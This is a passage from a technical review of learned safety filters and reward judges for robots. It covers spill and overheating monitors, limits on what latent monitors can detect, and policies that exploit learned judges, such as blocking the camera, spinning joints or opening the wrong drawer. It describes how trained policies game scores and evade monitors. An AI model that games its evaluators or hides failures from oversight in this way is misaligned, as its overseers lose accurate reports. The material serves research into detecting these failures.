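In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle, either full of rice or empty, over a plate. The hazard is a spill. The robot has a color camera on its wrist and a GelSight sensor on one finger, which records the deformation of a soft pad as an image. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 pouring and tilting motions, half of them with an empty bottle. They labeled a failure whenever more than five spilled grains were visible in the color image.

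With this labeling rule, the color camera can always detect a spill. But before the first grains fall, a full bottle and an empty one look the same, even though the same tilt is dangerous only with the full one. The finger sensor can help because a full bottle is heavier and presses differently on the pad.

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues trained a pouring policy to spill and ran it 50 times with a full bottle. Before each sequence of 16 actions, the world model predicted the result, and the researchers recorded the highest probability of failure over the predicted sequence. They set the threshold so that the filter never intervened. The color-only model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one.

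This problem is barely visible in overall accuracy. On held-out recordings, the color-only model predicted safety outcomes 16 steps ahead with 98.2% accuracy, and the model with touch reached 98.5%. Most of these cases are presumably easy, because the rice is already on the plate or the bottle is not close to tilting. When the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

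### Measuring what an image reveals

Kim and colleagues propose *mutual information* as a test for estimation gaps. Let Y be the safety label and X an observation. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Dividing by H(Y) gives the fraction of uncertainty about the label that the observation removes. The fraction is 0 if the observation carries no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label.

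The remaining uncertainty H(Y | X) is hard to compute for images, so the researchers estimate it with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output. If Q(Y | X) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label, then

$$I(Y;X)\;\ge\;H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log Q(Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side equals the true value only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Confident mistakes lower it sharply.

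| Task and input | Fraction of information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, color | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, color | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The color probe's accuracy of 0.870 is little evidence that it could detect overheating. Let p be the share of overheated images, t the fraction of those that a probe detects, and n the fraction of safe images it labels correctly. Accuracy is pt + (1 − p)n, and balanced accuracy is (t + n)/2. If overheated images were the minority, the infrared probe could have reached its two scores only if p was at most about 13%, and labeling every image safe would then have been at least as accurate as the color probe. With p in that range, the color probe's scores imply that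 it detected between 30% and 38% of the overheated images.

An engineer could have seen the gap with either balanced accuracy or mutual information. The wax results also come from a small sample. Kim and colleagues kept four of their 40 recordings for evaluation, though each contains many images.

In the rice experiment, color scores 0.962 and touch only 0.221, even though the robot needs touch to foresee a spill. The score reflects only whether an observation reveals the label at the same moment, so it can't detect a gap in prediction. Kim and colleagues look for that gap by comparing the world models' forecasts.

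A shortcut feature can also have high mutual information with the hazard. In the staged data for the cutting arm, half of the images were hazardous and the hand's side of the image matched the label 98% of the time. The side alone therefore removes 86% of the uncertainty about the hazard, more than infrared did for the wax. Once a policy turns the camera so that the hand always appears on the right, the same feature removes none. Low mutual information is a useful warning that the sensor may be inadequate, but a high value applies only to the data used to calculate it.

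### Infrared images during training only

Fitting every robot with an infrared camera would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues tried using one only in training. The third of their world models receives color images but has to reconstruct both the color and the infrared image from its internal representation. It can do this well only if the representation keeps any information about temperature that the color images and past actions provide.

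| World model | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness at intervention (limit 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Color and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Color, with infrared in training | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The third model's fallback lifted the pan every time. But the information measure for its encoder was only 0.15, slightly below the color-only model's 0.221, which makes sense because a training method cannot add information to a color image. The third model was better than the color-only model at predicting what each action leads to. On the F₁ score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, its 16-step predictions reached 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the color-only model and 0.986 for the model with infrared input. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the gain came from a better representation or from better predictions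 of how the representation changes.

A low information score therefore doesn't by itself mean that safe control is impossible. The fallback depends only on knowing that lifting is safer than staying, which doesn't require knowing the current temperature.

The filter with infrared only in training timed its interventions less well. If brightness rises evenly with temperature, the filter with infrared input stepped in at about 71°C on average, just below the limit, while the other stepped in at about 67°C, with nearly three times the spread. A cook using the second filter would often lose heating time for no reason. The trials also favored cautious filters, because lifting the pan was always the right response and the task policy had nothing to gain from staying. A rule that lifted the pan after one second would also have scored 20 out of 20.

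### A threshold calibrated on spills

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the world model unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the filter intervenes. They calibrated the threshold on the 50 spills with *conformal prediction*, the method behind Mootz and colleagues' bound. For each spill, they took the highest failure probability the model had predicted for the action sequence that caused it. They wanted to accept at most 12% of spills, so the formula for 50 cases sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these probabilities.

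This gave a threshold of 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the color-only model. The color-only threshold is so low because that model had given some real spills a probability close to zero. If a sequence's predicted probability of a spill reaches the threshold, the fallback takes over, for example by holding the arm still.

| Bottle | Color only: pours allowed | Color and touch: pours allowed |
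|---|---|---|
| Full (causes a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. Each filter let through 7 spills, close to the 6 expected at the 12% target. But the color-only filter allowed just 18% of harmless pours, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

The color-only filter allowed nearly the same share of full and empty bottles, as expected if it can't distinguish them. It is safe because it blocks almost every pour. Changing the threshold would not help, because a filter that scores full and empty bottles alike must allow both at the same rate. To allow 60% of harmless pours, it would also have to allow roughly 60% of spills. Calibration made the overconfident filter safer by making it block more pours, but could not help it distinguish full bottles from empty ones.

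A filter can meet a bound on its average miss rate and still miss one kind of hazard much more often. In the maze simulation that Mootz and colleagues used to measure how cautious filters are, a ball could hit the walls or a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's representation did not retain it. A filter calibrated to miss 2% of hazards missed 1.8% overall but 15.3% of those caused by the block.

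The bound also depends on the policy, as seen with the cutting arm's filter when training changed which hazards occurred. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating and testing with the same pouring policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular problem for robots that share a space with other agents, in which a new policy changes how the others behave, and therefore the data, while new calibration data change the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) finds that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, and adds an offset for how far the data may have shifted.

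### When no monitor can help

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, take up Kim and colleagues' question of when a learned representation is sufficient, and prove that in some systems nothing computed from it can guarantee safety. A simple case of their example has two quantities. The representation contains x₁, which the robot controls, but not x₂, which grows in proportion to its own size. Safety is h = 1 − x₁ − x₂, and the system is safe while h is at least zero. Suppose the robot does nothing and x₁ stays at zero. If x₂ starts at zero, h remains 1 forever. If x₂ starts at a small positive value g, then

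$$h(t)=1-g\,e^{t}$$

which eventually falls below any limit. The representation and the robot's actions are identical in both cases, so every monitor that uses only these must give the same output for both. The world model's predictions are also perfect, so checking them for errors reveals nothing.

The proof requires that the quantity leave no trace in the representation, that it grow by itself, and that the danger increase with it without limit. If the danger levels off, the robot can stay safe by always assuming the worst case. The proof does not contradict the calibrated bound, which limits how often a filter misses hazards on average but guarantees nothing about a particular run.

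Overheating wax is a milder case. The wax cannot get hotter than the plate, a lifted pan cools, and melting eventually leaves some trace in the image. The filter trained with infrared lifted the pan early, which is a sensible response to such a hazard. The empty and full bottles are closer to the example, because nothing in the color images before a spill distinguishes them.

### What would show a policy altering the sign

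The hardware experiments show that safe control can fail when a model has only a weak cue to the hazard, but they do not show a policy manipulating that cue.

In the wax task, training selected the fallback based on its classifier scores, but the recorded motions were all vertical, and raising or lowering the pan would not obviously make overheated wax look solid. Kim and colleagues stopped each trial either after a safe lift or when the classifier's output fell below zero, which indicated failure. The 17 trials without a lift therefore don't fit manipulation, since a successful manipulation would have kept the output from falling below zero. In the rice task, nobody trained the pouring policy against the score. The model underestimated spills because it lacked information about the bottle's contents.

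The hot-plate simulation comes closer to showing a policy that changes the cue but keeps the hazard, since the vehicle looked burnt only after it left the plate and the fallback kept it on the plate. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2025), the project page for the first version of the paper, describes this as avoiding the sight of failure instead of preventing failure. For the real arm, it reports only that the filter failed to provide safe actions. There is some doubt about the cause even in the simulation, because the vehicle started at rest and a fallback that had learned nothing useful might also have stayed put. A better test would start the vehicle moving toward the edge, because a fallback that braked to stay on the plate would be actively keeping the burnt appearance from showing.

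The missing experiment on the real robot needs a motion that changes the wax's appearance but not its temperature. The color camera could sit on a motorized mount that the policy controls, while a fixed infrared camera records the temperature for the researchers alone. The researchers would train one fallback against the color classifier with the mount free to move, a second with the mount locked, and a third with the mount free but a classifier that receives infrared. The first fallback would show signs of manipulation if it made certain camera movements much more often than the third, and the color classifier reported safety during them while the wax was above 72°C. The researchers could then turn the camera back without touching the pan. If the score returned to unsafe, the camera's angle had caused the low score.

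This comparison would show little unless the fallback reliably lifted the pan with the camera mount locked. The original color-only fallback left the pan on the plate in 85% of trials when it had no camera to turn, so its failures could not be attributed to the new motion. The version trained with infrared is a better starting point because it lifted the pan every time. If it stopped lifting the pan once it could turn the camera, and the color classifier still classified the scene as safe, the experiment would show that the policy had replaced a safe action with a change to the cue.

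## Simulated robots trained against learned judges

A simulator computes where every object is, so researchers can compare a learned judge's scores with what happened. This makes simulation the easiest place to look for policies that change a score without changing the outcome it stands for. Most such experiments used judges of preference or task progress. Three others used learned danger scores, but they were designed to improve training methods, not to look for these policies.

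### Accurate reward models and failing robots

Tien and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of causal confusion in rewards learned from preferences. In its three main tasks, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The reward model for the reaching task had 96.6% test accuracy, but the arm trained with it succeeded in only 10% of trials. The reward models predicted preference, meaning which of two trajectories is better, from numbers such as positions and joint angles instead of images.

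To create the data, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced some of its actions with random ones, from none of them to all of them. This gave 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs. The true reward determined which trajectory in each pair was better, so no human errors entered the labels. If r̂(A) is the judge's total score for trajectory A, the judge's predicted probability that B is better is

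$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{\hat r(B)}}{e^{\hat r(A)}+e^{\hat r(B)}}$$

and training adjusts r̂ so that these probabilities match the labels. The researchers then trained one policy on r̂ and another on the true reward, each for a million steps.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on the judge | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
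| Success of policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Judge's score for policy trained on the judge | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Judge's score for policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the judge scored the failing policy higher than the successful one in all three tasks. If reinforcement learning had failed to find good behavior, the failing policy would have scored lower. Reinforcement learning was therefore not at fault, because it produced the behavior that the judge rewarded.

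Increasing the training data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%. At reaching, it raised success only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In another test, with a simulated running robot, the judge trained on the full data scored the expert far above the policy trained on the judge, so the policy's poor result came from reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute the judge's better scoring to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the judge received as an input.

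### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast joint movement was associated with slightly higher reward, and the judge gave joint speed a small positive weight. The policy then spun the arm much faster than it had moved in the data.

A learned judge can give joint speed a small weight that barely affects its test accuracy. As an invented example, suppose the judge's score is 0.02 times the joint speed minus the distance to the target. If speeds in the data stay below 5, speed adds less than 0.1 to the score and seldom changes which trajectory ranks higher. At a speed of 100, it adds 2, while the arm gains only 0.2 by reaching a target 0.2 away. Joint speed is a shortcut feature because it has no effect on the true reward and the policy controls it directly.

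The spoon's error has a different cause. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, roughly −|d|, but the judge learned something close to d. In front of the face the two are identical:

$$-|d|=d\quad\text{for } d\le 0$$

Nearly all training trajectories approached from the front, so the data barely distinguished d from −|d|. Past the mouth, d keeps rising while −|d| falls. The judge rewarded d, so the policy moved the spoon toward the back of the head and beyond. The spoon's position does determine success, but the judge had learned the wrong function of it.

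This mistake may do less harm in an unsafety classifier. If the blade always approached the hand from the left in training, a classifier might learn that a blade farther to the right is more dangerous. It would raise false alarms about a blade well past the hand, but would still flag one touching it.

Tien and colleagues also removed the *distractors*, the inputs that do not affect the true reward. In the reaching task, these included joint angles and speeds. Removing them improved performance drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help, because the main error involved the spoon's position, a necessary input to the judge. Deleting inputs therefore fixes only some errors, and it requires a list of separate inputs, which a camera image does not provide.

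Scratching was even harder. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The judge's inputs contained all the information needed to determine this, but the policy turned the last section of the arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch. A larger network, more data and the removal of distractors did not fix this. Performance improved sharply once the researchers gave the judge an extra input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

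### Food that the judge could not observe

In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the judge. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. Its success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the judge could observe the food. Tien and colleagues do not explain why the 97.3% is so much higher than the 60.3% in their main results.

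A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the judge needed this information. The judge still scored preference, but this is the study's closest case to a missed hazard, because a spill is a physical event to avoid. Nearness to the mouth usually accompanied successful feeding, but the policy trained against the judge got near the mouth without feeding. The case resembles the opaque bottle of rice, except that here the researchers trained the policy against the deficient judge.

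### Penalties, label errors and new labels

The policies earned their high scores through behavior unlike the judge's training data, so Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the difference. They trained a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the training data from a policy's behavior, and used it to estimate the divergence between the two. They then subtracted this estimate from the reward, trying weights from 0.01 to 10. The results got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the discriminator too.

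This is consistent with the reweighting formula, in which a large β limits how far a policy can move toward missed hazards. The penalty in that formula comes from the policy's own action probabilities, but in this experiment it came from a second learned network that stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. The policy therefore had two imperfect scores to exploit instead of one.

Label errors also harmed policies more than the judges' test accuracy suggested. One simulated labeler chose between trajectories with some randomness, which mislabeled just under 3% of pairs. Judges trained on these labels had test accuracy at least as high as judges trained on perfect labels, but policies trained against them were far worse. Across such tests, some judges with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than judges with 98.5%.

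Collecting new labels during training did not solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, labeled the new pairs and continued training both the judge and the policy. The judge's test error remained very low while the policy's true performance remained poor. They call this experiment preliminary, and more trajectories per round might have worked better.

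### Cameras that hide the failure

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an earlier failure. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a reward model learned from their choices, so this judge also scored preference. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot was very probably simulated, since the post describes tests in simulated robotics and Atari games, but the post does not say so about this clip.

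The human evaluators also mistook the false grasp for a real one, so a reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly would still have rewarded it. More choices made from the same view would have reinforced the error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. Engineers who label danger from video face the same risk, which they can avoid by taking labels from a contact sensor or an infrared camera.

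For a project at Stanford University, students replaced the human evaluators with Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google with 27 billion parameters. The model judged task progress by scoring images of a simulated arm on how close the gripper was to a red target. Before training any policy on these scores, the students compared them with the true distances. The correlation between score and closeness was 0.6 when the gripper and target were at the same depth, but −0.2 when one was behind the other along the camera's line of sight.

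The geometry of a camera accounts for much of this. With focal length f, a point at position (X, Y, Z) relative to the camera appears in the image at

$$\left(\frac{fX}{Z},\;\frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

Multiplying a point's X, Y and Z by the same number does not change its image coordinates. A gripper anywhere on the straight line from the camera through the target therefore overlaps the target in the image, and only cues such as apparent size show the distance between them.

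The trained policy exploited this gap. Across 100 random targets, more than 80% of the gripper's final positions fell in a narrow corridor along the line of sight. The gripper came within 0.05 units of the target, the threshold for success, in only 7% of trials.

The students then rendered half of the parallel training environments from the front and half from the side. Lines of sight from the two cameras cross only at the target, so a policy without information about which camera will be used for scoring does best by reaching the target. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of trials ended within 0.12 units of the target. This is student work on one task with few training runs, and most trials still failed after the fix. It does show that training led a policy to the same blind spot the students had measured in advance.

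Lining objects up with the camera can make them look closer together than they are, but it can't make touching objects look far apart. It therefore fools a judge of success but would give an unsafety classifier a false alarm. A policy could instead make a dangerous gap look safe by bringing the camera closer. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a 2 cm gap parallel to the image spans 14 pixels at a distance of 1 m but 72 pixels at 20 cm. If the cutting arm's classifier relied on the gap in pixels, moving the wrist camera toward the hand would lower the unsafety score while the blade stayed just as close to the hand.

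### High scores from vision-language judges

The student project covered one task, while *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 40, most in four simulators and six on a real robot. Each policy started with random movements and learned only from a judge's scores. The judges scored success rather than danger, estimating from video how much progress the robot had made toward a goal such as "open the drawer".

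The researchers compared *perceived success*, the judge's highest progress score in an episode, with *true success*, the highest true reward, averaging each over episodes. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, most failed policies had high perceived success and low true success. The paper's own judge, SOLE-R1, is a smaller model trained on robot videos to explain what changed at each step and then estimate progress. Most policies that failed with SOLE-R1 had low values for both, because its scores gave them too little guidance to learn the task. Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro.

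The researchers also reviewed 100 episodes by hand, from simulation and the real robot, and gave each failure one main cause.

| Main cause of the judge's error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on proximity, alignment or similar cues | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
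| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

In proximity or alignment errors, a judge gives credit for scenes such as a gripper near a handle it has not pulled, or an object lined up with a container but not released. The share of these errors was similar for all four judges, but SOLE-R1 typically gave such scenes moderate scores instead of full marks. The table probably understates how often the other judges relied on these cues, because Schroeder and colleagues' category for successes that the images contradicted also includes cases where a judge mistook closeness for a grasp.

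Part of SOLE-R1's credit for proximity may come from its labels. For simulated training videos, the researchers calculated progress from

$$y=(1-\beta)\,y_{\text{gripper–object}}+\beta\,y_{\text{object–goal}}$$

where the two terms are distances, β is a weight chosen for each task, and progress rises as y falls. A gripper that approaches an object and stops there has therefore made real progress according to the label. A label that marks only physical contact as hazardous does not build in this kind of partial credit, though a classifier trained on it could still learn to use proximity as a cue.

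For SOLE-R1's training data, the researchers inserted random actions into some simulated demonstrations so that the robot failed in realistic ways. When they left these demonstrations out and used only near-expert videos, some of them partly reversed, policies exploited the judge much more often. They hovered near objects, aligned themselves with targets or hid failures from view. For an unsafety classifier, the corresponding examples would be hazards in scenes that look safe, and staged data may lack them.

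GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are older than the models that Dan tested on misleading distance cues, so these failure rates may not hold for current judges. But a policy trained from scratch against a judge can find errors that a fixed set of images would miss, because the policy keeps searching for scenes that score well.

### What constrained training with learned danger scores has tested

These results do not apply directly to policies trained under a cost budget, because such a policy has no reason to lower its danger score further once it meets the limit. Three papers describe policies trained with learned danger scores in simulators that also reported the true cost. None of the three distinguishes a policy that changed the cue but kept the hazard from ordinary error, such as random noise in the scores or a policy that never met the budget on predicted cost.

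To separate them, researchers would have to take the same steps as for the missing wax experiment. They would compare the trained policy's predicted and true costs, then reset the suspected cue while leaving the hazard in place.

### Safety through feedback

Chirra and colleagues retrain their classifier as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy acts, a script uses the simulator's true cost to label selected stretches of its behavior, and the updated classifier's danger scores serve as the cost for the next policy update.

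Their guarantee that the ideal classifier's only errors are false alarms follows from how they label stretches. Suppose a state and an action occur together m times in stretches labeled safe and n times in stretches labeled unsafe. The classifier estimates the probability that the pair is safe as

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

and the pair costs 1 if this is below one half. A hazardous pair never appears in a safe stretch, so its m is zero and its cost is 1. A harmless pair gets the same cost if n exceeds m, which is a false alarm.

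The formula gives 0/0 for a pair that nobody has labeled. In practice, a neural network still scores the pair, using whatever features it shares with labeled ones. Suppose the cutting arm's labeled data contain no wrist angle above 30 degrees. If the wrist is at 60 degrees and the blade is at the hand, the guarantee does not apply, and a network that relies on which side of the image the hand is on may give a low score.

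The proof also requires inputs that distinguish hazardous situations from safe ones. If a full and an empty bottle produce the same input, the empty bottle's safe labels also apply to the full one. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe stretches, the estimate is exactly one half, and the rule assigns both bottles a cost of 0.

Fresh labels could correct such errors, but to save effort, the method requests them only for trajectories with enough new states. It converts each state to a short binary code and counts the state as new if that code has not appeared before. A policy could therefore change a cue without triggering a request if the codes stay the same.

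The learned costs worked fairly well in the tests. On an obstacle task with a true cost limit of 40, a simple simulated robot averaged a true cost of 35.1 and a car-like one averaged 41.3. A standard method that used the true cost also exceeded the limit with the car, at 41.7 in its best run, so the small excess does not indicate a shortcut.

A transfer experiment in the same paper addresses the question more directly. Chirra and colleagues froze the cost learned with the simple robot and trained a four-legged robot against it from scratch, so no new labels could correct the classifier. On the obstacle task, the new robot's true cost averaged 37.3 against the limit of 40, compared with 40.9 when trained on the true cost. On a task that required staying within boundaries, it broke the constraint in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained on the true cost. Each average covers only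 three training runs, but the results show that a policy can train against a fixed danger score and still respect the true limit.

The classifier's inputs may explain this success. The researchers left out the robot's own velocity and acceleration and kept the simulated distance readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles. This removed cues like the joint speed that misled the judge of the reaching arm. The remaining inputs were closely tied to the hazard, so the robot had few ways to change the score other than moving away from the obstacle. A classifier that uses images from a wrist camera lacks this protection.

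### Assigning blame within a trajectory

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) consider a case with less information. A labeler marks only whether a trajectory has broken an unknown limit by a certain point, and the method has to work out which steps were responsible. Its judge also scores danger. At each step t it outputs a factor q_t between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred so far. The cost of a step is −ln q_t, which is 0 for a factor of 1 and 0.69 for a factor of 0.5.

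If the policy must keep at least 90% of trajectories acceptable, the average total cost per trajectory can be at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, a policy within this limit has an average predicted probability of acceptable trajectories of at least 90%. Whether 90% of its trajectories are actually acceptable depends on how accurate the judge is on the new policy's behavior.

Of the three papers, Low and colleagues' comes closest to the problem of shortcuts, in an experiment that varies how often the labeler marks a trajectory. They suggest that with fewer labels, the judge has more trouble distinguishing behavior that only occurs alongside violations from behavior that is "diagnostic" of them. On one walking task with a true cost limit of 25, the average true cost was 22.6 with a label every 20 steps, 29.6 with one every 40 and 28.0 with one every 100, though results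 varied widely between runs. On another walking task, the cost did not rise with less frequent labels.

However, a behavior is diagnostic in their sense if it is much more common in rejected trajectories than in accepted ones, and a behavior that only correlates with the hazard can meet that definition. In the staged data for the cutting arm, "hand on the left" occurs almost entirely in hazardous examples, so it would be blamed even though it does no harm. More frequent labels would help only if some of them covered moments when the hand was on the left and there was no hazard.

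The paper's checks on the learned costs concern timing. The costs tend to peak near the step at which a trajectory breaks the limit and are low during steps with no true cost, so the judge identifies roughly when things go wrong. These checks don't show which feature the judge uses, because a cue that appears at the same moment as the hazard would produce the same peak.

True cost alone also does not show why a policy exceeded its limit. In the main comparison, a simple method with a learned cost averaged a true cost of 284 on a hopping task with a limit of 25. The results table does not give the policy's predicted cost. If it was low, the policy had found hazards the judge missed, and if it was high, training had failed to keep the predicted cost within budget. Even a method that used the true cost averaged 29.1 on this task, so some of the excess is unrelated to learned scores.

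### Errors in a hazard critic

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that learns a policy from recorded data without new interaction. FOCAL trains a *hazard critic* to estimate the worst violation that would follow an action if the robot acted as safely as it could afterward. The data contain cost labels, so the critic has to predict future danger but not learn what counts as dangerous. When the robot acts, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those the critic classifies as unsafe and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted hazard.

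FOCAL kept its average true cost within the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks, but the limit allows some violations. On one driving task with a limit of 5, it averaged 4.7 per episode. Its training also keeps the policy close to recorded actions, which leaves it less room to discover new hazards than the reaching arm had.

The paper's theory describes how errors in a critic affect a policy update. For action a in state s, let μ(s, a) be the critic's average error over repeated training runs. The average update then differs from the correct one by at most

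$$K\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{a}\bigl[\mu(s,a)\bigr]}$$

where the variance is over the actions that the policy considers, and K depends on the size of the update and the form of the policy. Keswani and colleagues attribute the variation in errors to random differences between training runs, such as the network's initial weights. A shortcut would mostly appear in μ instead, because every run on the same data could learn the same cue.

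The bound fits the earlier distinction between cues that the policy can and cannot change. If dim ceiling lights make the critic underestimate the hazard equally for every action, the variance of μ is zero and the update is correct on average. If turning the wrist camera causes the underestimate, μ differs between actions. Suppose two wrist angles are equally likely, and the critic makes no error at the first but underestimates the hazard by 0.8 at the second. The square root in the bound is then 0.4, so the error can push the policy toward the second angle.

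The experiments report reward and true cost but do not measure μ. To guard against underestimates, FOCAL trains two hazard critics and uses the higher output. This helps when their errors are independent, but both critics learn from the same data, so a cue that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

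## Drawer and stacking experiments in simulation and on a physical robot

The reaching arm that learned to spin rarely reached its target, so measuring task success would have revealed the problem. Luo and colleagues found a less obvious problem by training the same robot policy against a learned judge and against the true outcome. Training against the judge made the policy better at its task but also more likely to act on the wrong object. The judge scored task success, not danger. But unlike the experiments with learned danger scores, the study counted each kind of failure separately. It also repeated the main comparison on a physical arm.

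### The requested drawer and the distractor

A simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it, the *distractor*, starts nearly half open. A run is a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer ends up less than 54 mm open and the arm pulls the distractor out by more than another 20 mm. All other failures count as "other failures". The simulator measures both drawers, but the judge receives only images and the instruction.

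The main judge was Robometer, a vision-language model trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026, *ROBOMETER*). For each run it received eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. There was some reason to expect it to detect the wrong drawer, because its training included videos paired with the instruction for a different task and labeled as no progress. Liang and colleagues also reported that an earlier judge, RoboReward, often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. In their trials, a real arm reached 85% success when trained with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. Luo and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward as their second judge.

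In the control, the reward was true completion, meaning the final opening of the middle drawer as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. The starting policy, the training algorithm and the 5,040 practice runs were the same for every reward. The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. In 512 test runs, it opened the requested drawer 88 times (17%) and the wrong one 72 times (14%). The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

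| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 (6.9 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.4) |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−1.9 to 5.2) |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five runs with the Robometer reward. In the five runs with true completion as the reward, the change ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. Three more runs with each reward on a second machine gave similar results. Across all eight Robometer runs, other failures fell by 20.1 points, replaced about equally by successes and wrong-drawer failures. With true completion, other failures fell by 16.4 points, and successes replaced nearly all of them.

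The gap between the two rewards stayed between 7.9 and 10.9 points for thresholds from 5 to 50 mm, so the choice of 20 mm doesn't explain the result. Both sets of policies ended about equally far from the starting policy in KL divergence, so a larger overall change in the Robometer policies doesn't explain it either.

Luo and colleagues also tried the training recipe published with Robometer, which rewards progress throughout the run and stops when the judge detects success. Wrong-drawer failures still rose 9.2 points more than in training on true completion. From a second starting policy, which already had some training against learned judges, training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. The rise in wrong-drawer failures was smaller, but still 5.3 points above the change in a control trained on true completion.

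### The same policies on a Franka arm

For the hardware test, the researchers built the cabinet at full scale in front of a Franka Research 3 arm and ran the policies from simulation on the arm without further training. They tested the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on true completion. Each of 120 rounds included one trial of the starting policy, one of a Robometer-trained policy and one of a policy trained on true completion, in random order. Success now required an opening of at least 6 cm.

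| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | Wrong-drawer failures in each batch of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% | 3, 4, 3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% | 9, 11, 9 |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 3, 5, 4 |

The difference of 14.2 points between the two trained groups, a comparison the researchers chose before the first trial, has a 95% interval of 4.2 to 25.0. The gains in success are less certain, because 120 trials per group are too few to distinguish an increase of 6.7 points from chance. An earlier hardware study with the other starting policy found differences in the same direction, with wrong-drawer failures in 22.5% of trials before training, 37.5% after Robometer and 17.5% after true completion. But it had only 40 trials per policy and one training run per reward, so those differences could also be due to chance.

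### Why the usual checks passed

An engineer would normally check that a learned judge separates successes from failures before using it. A common measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1. Robometer's AUC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 runs.

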